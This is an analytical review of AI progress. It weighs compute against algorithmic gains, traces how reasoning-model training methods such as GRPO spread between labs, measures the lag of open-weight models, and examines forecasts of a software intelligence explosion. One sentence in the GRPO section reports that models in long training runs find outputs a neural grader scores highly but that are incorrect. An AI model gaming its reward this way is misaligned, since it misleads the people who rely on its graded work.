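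Mertens and colleagues checked their results by dropping all 16 models with compute estimates from that outside source. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, and compute still appears to be the largest cause of the improvement. (The published total for this check, +2.5, is a mistake, since the scores imply +1.8 and the listed parts add up to +1.2.)

A more serious problem with the check is that the study puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Multiplying all 671 billion by the 14.8 trillion training tokens and by 6 gives a result close to the study's figure, but only the active parameters take part in the computation.

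The table recalculates the contribution of compute with different estimates. It keeps the slope of 0.789 and assumes that GPT-4.5's chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. Refitting the regression would also change the slope, so the results are approximate.

| Later model and compute estimate | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Log-odds from compute | Share of the improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
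| GPT-4.5, as in the study | 5,000 | 2.9 | 115% |
| GPT-4.5, 100,000 chips for 165 days | 720 | 2.3 | 89% |
| GPT-4.5, 40,000 chips for 90 days | 160 | 1.7 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3, as in the study | 79 | 1.5 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters only | 4 | 0.5 | 26% |

Compute remains the main cause of the improvement up to GPT-4.5 under any of these estimates, but this is not true for DeepSeek-V3, so the check does not support the general conclusion. The same miscount would make DeepSeek look inefficient. If Mertens and colleagues counted DeepSeek's other mixture-of-experts models this way, their estimate of its developer effect, the lowest in the study, is too low.

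### One slope for models of every size

The conversion into compute factors assumes that a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by the same amount for all models, but the study's results for smaller samples suggest that the amount differs between models.

| Sample | Models | Slope per tenfold compute | Shared gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
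| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 51 |

The slope for the larger models is less than half that for the smaller ones. Using it for the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 reduces the contribution of compute from 2.9 to 1.7, which is about two thirds of the improvement, even with the study's figure for GPT-4.5. Errors in the recorded compute may have caused part of the difference between the slopes, because random errors in an explanatory variable flatten its slope, and the closed models with the least reliable figures are mostly large.

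The shared gain varies even more, from 1.7-fold to 51-fold. Each half has 61 models, too few to make either figure reliable, but together they show that 7.5 is an average over very different groups.

Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference has a standard error of 0.19, so it could easily be due to chance. Scale-dependent improvements, which help more as compute grows, would tend to raise the slope, and the test is too imprecise to rule them out.

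Other checks changed the results little. Mertens and colleagues replaced the three periods with quarters and then with a monthly trend, used asymmetric versions of the log-odds formula, and added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the major developers. These are useful tests of the statistical form, but they all use the same compute figures.

### Efficiency, missing compute or familiar questions

Microsoft's factor of 60 has at least three possible explanations. Its Phi models might learn more from each unit of compute, stronger models might have produced some of their training data, or the training data might resemble the test questions.

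For Nvidia, missing compute is clearly part of the explanation. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model in the second pair, by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the rest on the larger model's outputs. The study records only enough compute for Minitron to process about 100 billion tokens, so the figure covers just the retraining. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens had taken about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times as much as Flan-UL2. The 50-fold saving is real for a company that already owns the larger model, but it doesn't mean Nvidia could have trained such a model from scratch with 50 times less compute.

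Generating text with GPT-4o for Microsoft's phi-4 added only about a quarter to phi-4's compute, far too little to explain Microsoft's factor of 60. The addition would be larger if it included a share of the compute used to train GPT-4o.

The resemblance between the training data and the test is harder to assess. Microsoft designed much of Phi's data to be like textbooks and exercises, and MMLU-Pro consists of academic multiple-choice questions. Such data could teach general reasoning efficiently, or it could mainly prepare a model for exams. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5 and got broadly similar results, with an 11-fold shared gain and somewhat larger developer effects. But MATH Level 5 is also an academic test, and a developer could have prepared for both.

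The choice of test can greatly affect how much compute distillation appears to save. According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the saving in pre-training compute for the same models was several-fold on GPQA Diamond but several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts, which a test of reasoning would not measure.

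Microsoft's advantage also comes mainly from its small models. Across the full sample, it appears 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek, but among the larger half of the major developers' models the ratio is only 1.3. xAI appears less than a quarter as efficient as Microsoft in the full sample, but more than five times as efficient among the larger models. DeepSeek's compute figures make the comparison with DeepSeek doubtful, and both comparisons rest on few models. Still, the factor of 60 for Microsoft should not be applied to frontier models. An advantage that shrinks with model size could still be real, as Muon's was in the tests by Wen and colleagues.

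### Models released after the study

The data end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, which OpenAI and others trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left them out because training compute doesn't include the compute these models use while answering. Including them didn't change the Shapley shares but made progress at the frontier appear less dependent on compute.

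Later releases moved further in that direction. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Compute's contribution to the improvement between these two models would therefore be negative. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training methods could achieve the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. It expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing fast enough to soon make up a large part of the total.

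Large differences in pre-training efficiency persist too. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's models with the best open-weight base models by their loss on private code, recent research papers and unpublished mathematics problems. Magic's models matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 48 times less compute on code, 21 times less on mathematics papers and 127 times less on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic removed documents that overlapped with its training data, so leaked text is an unlikely explanation, though it had also chosen that data to favour programming and AI research. It attributes the gain to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. It also found that many ideas that helped tiny models did not help large ones.

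Such a gain would more than make up for a tenfold gap in compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not close that gap through better methods, since the leaders also innovate and can copy published work. Magic's comparison covers only open-weight models. The leading closed developers do not release their base models, so they too could be much more efficient than DeepSeek.

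## Reasoning models: how a new method spread from one laboratory to others

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first of the reasoning models that Mertens and colleagues left out of their main analysis. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained the model. Alibaba and Google released previews of their own reasoning models in late 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released one similar in ability to o1 and described its method in detail, and xAI and Anthropic followed in February. On some tests, the new method improved results roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. Its rapid spread helps explain how companies with much less compute stay only a few months behind the leaders, though people disagree about how such methods mainly spread.

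### Training on checkable answers

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a longer chain of thought lets it do more computation on a hard problem. It also lets the model record partial results. Earlier models could write a chain of thought when users asked them to work step by step. The new idea was to improve the chain of thought with large-scale reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely.

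*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how this works. DeepSeek started with the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. Each training step used 32 questions:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each question.
2. A program rewards attempts that reach the right answer or, for code, pass a set of tests. It also rewards attempts that follow the required format.
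3. The program compares each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question, using A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation).
4. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. It also limits how far the model can change in one update and how far it can drift from a recent copy of itself.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its A is +3.87, so rare successes count for more. If all 16 fail, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

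This algorithm is called GRPO. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the compute needed to train that network. DeepSeek also chose not to use a neural network to grade answers to reasoning problems, because models in long training runs tend to find outputs that such a network scores highly but that are incorrect.

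The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, although nothing in the reward favoured length, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. The starting model was the same throughout, so the higher accuracy is fairly direct evidence of the training's effect, though part of the improvement came from the extra computation in longer answers.

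R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the full R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. The company next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, including the best of the model's own answers, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. Only this last round used neural networks as judges, for qualities such as helpfulness. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, explains that using such judges was feasible only once the model's reasoning was well established.

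### What each developer released

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to improve its chain of thought. It reported that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time to answer, but did not describe the algorithm, the training data or the model's size. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, citing "competitive advantage", user experience and its plans for monitoring the model.

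The table compares accuracy with one answer per question. The figures for R1 come from Epoch AI.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 50.6% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |

R1 was slightly better than o1 at competition mathematics but worse at science. In science it was also slightly worse than o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released the day it announced o1.

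Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024 and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December, both as previews before R1. The table lists their later, stronger models, with dates from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | Open weights |
| Grok-3 mini | xAI | 19 February 2025 | 160 | Closed |
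| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | Closed |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 6 March 2025 | 175 | Open weights |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 194 | Closed |

DeepSeek published by far the most: the algorithm, the reward rules, many training settings, the weights of R1 and several smaller models.

Release dates are a poor guide to how long replication took. DeepSeek used an early version of R1 to help train DeepSeek-V3, released in late December 2024, so it had a working reasoning model within about three and a half months of o1-preview's release. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, five months before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI had probably also finished o1 some time before announcing it.

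### A gain of about ten times

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a compute-equivalent gain of 9. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

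They did the same for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that 3.7 was 3.5 with reasoning training. Across both families and three benchmarks, the gains ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10.

Users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning, which let Ho and Berg measure how much of the gain depended on it. About half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 3, remained without it, and they credit this part to training. But even with extended reasoning off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so longer answers may also explain some of this part. Extended reasoning multiplied the number of tokens by a further 10 to 20, which raises the cost of every answer.

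The estimate could also be too low. Newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. It therefore overstates the effect of compute and understates how much more GPT-4o would need to match o1. Ho and Berg think the gain on these benchmarks is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer. That is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 9.6-fold gain from the Transformer, but not with the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets.

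Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, but it raised scores by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Models barely improved at creative writing or at guessing a photograph's location. Ho and Berg suspect that these skills are harder to reward automatically than mathematics, but they also found exceptions, including a test of open-ended answers on which reasoning models did well.

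### Routes between developers

DeepSeek drew on published research for R1, as well as on the hints in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI researchers had published PPO in 2017, and DeepSeek simplified it into GRPO, which it used for R1. Moonshot AI took the Muon optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun and modified it for large models, producing MuonClip. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists MuonClip among many techniques that developers of open models have described in papers. It also reports that training with MuonClip ran for 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss.

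Open weights let developers build directly on one another's models. DeepSeek, for example, made some of its small reasoning models by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on text generated by R1. But weights do not show how a developer prepared its data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

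People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, though outsiders can seldom tell which methods they bring. Epoch AI mentions people who moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its own open-weight model in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). We can't tell from these cases how much compute their knowledge saved.

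A developer can also train on the outputs of a rival's model. Anthropic has accused three competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At around 10,000 tokens each, they would contain 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs. Some researchers have sought independent evidence by comparing the words that different models overuse. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such comparisons deserve.

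DeepSeek's own distilled models give a better idea of what this route can transfer.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5, trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5, trained on R1's outputs | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5, trained on R1's outputs | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

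Distillation transferred a narrow skill to a small model very effectively. The 7-billion-parameter model beat o1-preview at competition mathematics only four months after o1-preview was released. But it did slightly worse than GPT-4o on science questions, which require more factual knowledge.

Knowing that something is possible can also help. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners seriously attempted once someone had run it. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a protein-folding system, within seven months of AlphaFold2's release, knowing AlphaFold2's general structure but not its details. RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute and reached an average TM-score of 0.80 on a standard test, compared with 0.90 for AlphaFold2. For reasoning models, competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and kept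 improving with scale. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so competitors could not simply copy it through ordinary access, and R1 therefore looks more like a rediscovery guided by these hints than like distillation.

Methods also flow from smaller developers to larger ones. A language model normally stores keys and values for every earlier token, which takes up a lot of memory when texts are long. DeepSeek published a method called multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a compressed version instead. Moonshot AI adopted MLA for Kimi K2, whose overall architecture closely follows DeepSeek-V3's. The leading American companies publish too little to show what they have borrowed, although Epoch AI points out that they still follow the academic literature.

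R1 also changed how other companies release models. Baidu, a Chinese company that had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for releasing the weights of ERNIE 4.5. OpenAI released its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025 (timeline in Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*).

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a lag by counting how long ago a leading model first reached a follower's score. The result depends on the test and on which developers count as followers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI uses its own combined index, the ECI, for both open-weight and Chinese models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version limited to cybersecurity tests. Mozilla instead compared the length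 of the tasks that models can complete.

| Follower | Leader | What the test measures | Period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | Closed models | General ability (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | Closed models | General ability (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Open-weight models | Closed models | General ability (Epoch AI) | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
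| Open-weight models | Closed models | Task length (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity | Closed models | Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models | American models | General ability (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November. After a release, the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so lags measured at release are shorter than averages taken over every day, such as Epoch AI's.

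The gap between Chinese and American models averaged 7 months but ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April. Kimi K2.6 surpassed it by about 4 points in April 2026, so the average is not a current estimate.

The cybersecurity figure is more recent. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores rely on only a few tests. The October estimate falls within the range given in May 2026 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios contrasted his estimate with the release ten weeks later of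 Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on important benchmarks, but general benchmarks do not test the capabilities Amodei meant.

Estimates of how quickly open models caught up with the reasoning method vary with the test used. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, which developers can prepare for, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. It found the smallest gap around R1's release. On Raschka's index, however, R1 was 130 days behind at release, further than Llama 3.1 in 2024 (71 days) or Kimi K3 in 2026 (95 days). On the tasks in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models had not matched o1 after 11 months.

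All these measures also depend on release dates. As Raschka points out, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

### Data, talent or compute

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that trailing developers catch up because data drives progress and is easy to distil. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. A person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers have added more and better data, including work by hundreds of human experts for each skill. Rivals can collect a model's outputs through its public interface, but they can't see its training settings or small changes to its architecture. If those hidden details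 drove most progress, he reasons, open models would be more than four months behind.

Patel counts reinforcement learning as data generation, because it uses compute to find correct solutions and then trains the model on them. The same gain can fall into different categories, since reasoning came from a change to the training method for DeepSeek and from better data for Qwen2.5, the student model.

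His argument is weakest in assuming that methods are hard to copy. DeepSeek reproduced a closed method within months, without access to o1's raw reasoning, and then published its own version. One would expect a short lag if either data or methods were easy to copy.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, puts more weight on talent and resources. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), he accepts that distillation matters but argues that Kimi K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation to be the whole explanation. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that with R1 a company switched to a new method unusually fast, whereas Kimi K3 came from steady work on data, algorithms, architecture and training environments. Original methods such as GRPO and MLA are also evidence of research skill. But the leading American companies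 also have skilled researchers, and they pay junior ones about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI argues that compute largely determines who can compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Copying is of limited help, because a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do most of the research themselves. Epoch AI expects distillation to reduce the compute needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

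A rough calculation shows that short lags are also consistent with this view. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute at every date but equally good methods. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the follower lags by ln 10/ln G years. The table assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year. The last column also assumes that distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a further factor of three.

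| Yearly gain from better methods | Lag without distillation | Lag with distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 10 months | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 4 months |

The measured lags of three to seven months fit several of these cases. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would lag by just under five months, and even a tenfold disadvantage would not mean a lag of years. A four-month lag therefore does not show that data matters more than compute. But the estimate already includes whatever followers gain from copying and distillation, so it cannot show which of the two matters.

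Comparing Amazon with China's Moonshot AI provides some evidence that compute does not explain everything. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and only about 10% to China. Yet Amazon Ergo was almost three months further behind than Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A firm conclusion would require knowing how much compute each company used for its model, but the comparison suggests that Moonshot AI had better methods, better data or more help from distillation.

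Changes in access to the leading models would help separate these explanations. If distillation is the main cause of the lag, followers should fall further behind when leading companies sell their best models only to selected customers or hide more of their outputs. If compute is the main cause, the lag should grow as American companies build larger data centres, even if access stays the same. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two to three years. By July, Interconnects put the gap at perhaps 3–5 months, down from 6–9, which is some evidence against that forecast. The evidence would be stronger if the gap stayed short on private tests as well as public ones.

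A controlled experiment would be more direct. A developer could train copies of one base model with equal compute, some on a rival's outputs and others with its own reinforcement learning, and test them all on private questions. It could then repeat the experiment with an older training recipe to compare the value of the data with that of the method.

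## Automated AI research with a fixed compute budget: what the sources imply for forecasts

Forecasters disagree about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more automated researchers, who would then find further improvements. If each round of improvement came faster than the last, there would be a software intelligence explosion. The forecasts extrapolate from past algorithmic progress, so they depend on how much of that progress came from new ideas rather than growing compute. Many current estimates are so close to the threshold for an explosion that a modest correction can reverse the forecast.

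### Why the dividing line is 1

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the argument with a toy model. A fixed amount of hardware initially runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Each doubling takes more papers than the last, because the easiest ideas are found first. The table compares two rates at which the number of papers needed per doubling might grow.

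| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (growing 1.5-fold) | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling of efficiency requires three times as many papers as the one before, progress slows down, because the number of researchers only doubles. If it requires 1.5 times as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months, although real software would reach physical limits first.

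The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency A is then proportional to E^r, where E is all the research done so far. For A to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Twice as many researchers then work on the next doubling, so it takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one. This factor is exactly 1 when r is 1. A smaller r makes each doubling slower than the one before, and a larger r makes it faster. The two cases in the table correspond to values of about 0.63 and 1.7.

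Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold within a year.

### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers estimate r from the years in which humans did the research. If efficiency and research effort both grew at steady exponential rates,

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

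Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. By this measure, r is above 1 if efficiency improves more than 2.4-fold a year. The table applies the same staff growth rate to the yearly efficiency gains from earlier sections.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Yearly gain | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- |
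| Patel and Han, newer recipes only | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Patel and Han, newer recipes and data | 1.57 | 0.52 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, reconstruction to 2023 | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Ho and colleagues, perplexity | 3 | 1.28 |
| Ho's best guess | 10 | 2.7 |

These values are rough because most of the efficiency estimates cover earlier years, when research effort may have grown at a different rate. Published estimates of r show a similar spread. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models, and most of the ranges include 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the 1.89 figure, measured research effort by counting papers on language processing. That count leaves out borrowed ideas such as residual connections, which came from image recognition.

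Most of these estimates also measure training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers that fit on a cluster depends on the compute needed to run a model. Tadepalli relies mainly on running efficiency and estimates an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

His model adds a condition on capability. Research tasks depend on one another, so tasks that only humans can do would eventually hold up the rest unless AI learned to do them quickly enough. He estimates from the growth of AI time horizons that the returns on capability are 3.45, well above the required 1. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he does not treat this as the probability of an explosion. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together.

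### If past gains needed growing compute

In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that earlier estimates of r contain errors in both directions. Several use a threefold yearly improvement in efficiency, but he thinks the true rate is nearer tenfold, which would raise r. However, these estimates also attribute all of the improvement to research effort, sometimes together with experiments. If much of it appeared only because developers trained larger models, as the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers suggests, the estimates are too high. Ho considers an explosion less likely than he used to, though he does not rule it out.

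Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this correction, using the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. At the compute budgets of 2025, the total efficiency gain was 21,400-fold. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same methods gave a 155-fold gain. Forethought spreads these gains over the eight years from 2017, which gives doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012, which lengthens the doubling times to about 11 and 21 months. With either start date, fixing compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP halves the rate of progress and therefore halves r, so a value of 1.28 would fall to 0.64.

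The size of the correction depends on the level at which compute is fixed. A company that had owned the hardware of 2025 since 2012 would have seen the whole 21,400-fold gain without buying another chip, because the Transformer would have had its full advantage as soon as someone invented it. Automated researchers would also start with very large clusters, so their progress would depend largely on how many methods that work well at that scale remain undiscovered.

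Forethought therefore thinks that scale dependence could support either forecast. Larger budgets make new kinds of method worthwhile, but researchers may have explored only a few of the methods that today's budgets allow. Ho is more doubtful because he thinks that if methods with large gains at current budgets were easy to find, someone would probably have found them already. He accepts, though, that a huge number of very capable AI researchers might do better.

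### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, who writes for Forethought, accepts that scale dependence makes a software intelligence explosion less likely. But in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he argues that the correction is small if companies measure progress over short periods. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with better methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.

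| Test of the 2026 methods | Compute used (FLOP) | Compute the 2025 methods would need (FLOP) | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At 2026 compute | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 |
| At 2025 compute | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |

A company would naturally report the 3.3-fold gain. But it could not have trained the larger model on fixed hardware, so the 2.5-fold gain is the right one for forecasting an intelligence explosion. If research effort grew 2.4-fold a year, using the smaller gain would lower r from 1.40 to 1.07.

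The invented numbers assume that the gain grows roughly as training compute to the power 0.26. The exponent for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 0.34. If a whole year's improvements depended on scale that strongly, the gain at the old compute would be 2.3-fold and r would be 0.96. So Davidson is right that a yearly measurement needs only a moderate correction, but that correction can matter when r is so close to 1.

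His reply also applies only to companies' internal measurements, such as the rumoured gains of tenfold a year. It gives less support to estimates based on Ho and colleagues' threefold figure, which comes from 11 years of rapidly growing compute. Davidson was less confident eleven weeks earlier, when he wrote in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with fixed training compute, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Companies could settle much of the question by training models with their newest methods and the previous year's compute, then publishing the results.

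### How much compute discoveries need

Fixed hardware would limit experiments as well as final training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute it took to discover them. Each estimate is the total compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced the innovation.

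| Innovation | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla's scaling law | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

All the experiments in the Transformer paper together took about as much compute as the $73 nanochat run. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

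That conclusion rests on counting every innovation equally, although the Transformer saved vastly more compute than RMSNorm. The estimates also exclude failed experiments, earlier research and most later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that needed training runs, the compute used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover 2.5 million projects the size of the Transformer's, but only about 260 the size of the last one in the table. Researchers may have used more compute partly because they had more hardware, and they might manage with smaller experiments if compute were scarce.

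Small experiments can produce a new method without showing whether it works in a large model. This matters if the number of automated researchers grows while the compute for their experiments does not. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether additional research labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, it can. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier models, progress requires more of both. The data are not sufficient to show which model is right.

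Ho and Whitfill considered a case between these extremes, in which research effort is proportional to

compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

The exponents come from an estimate that companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. With fixed compute, doubling the number of researchers would then increase effective research by only 26%. The relevant value of r falls to a third of the original, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, including the 1.89 for language models.

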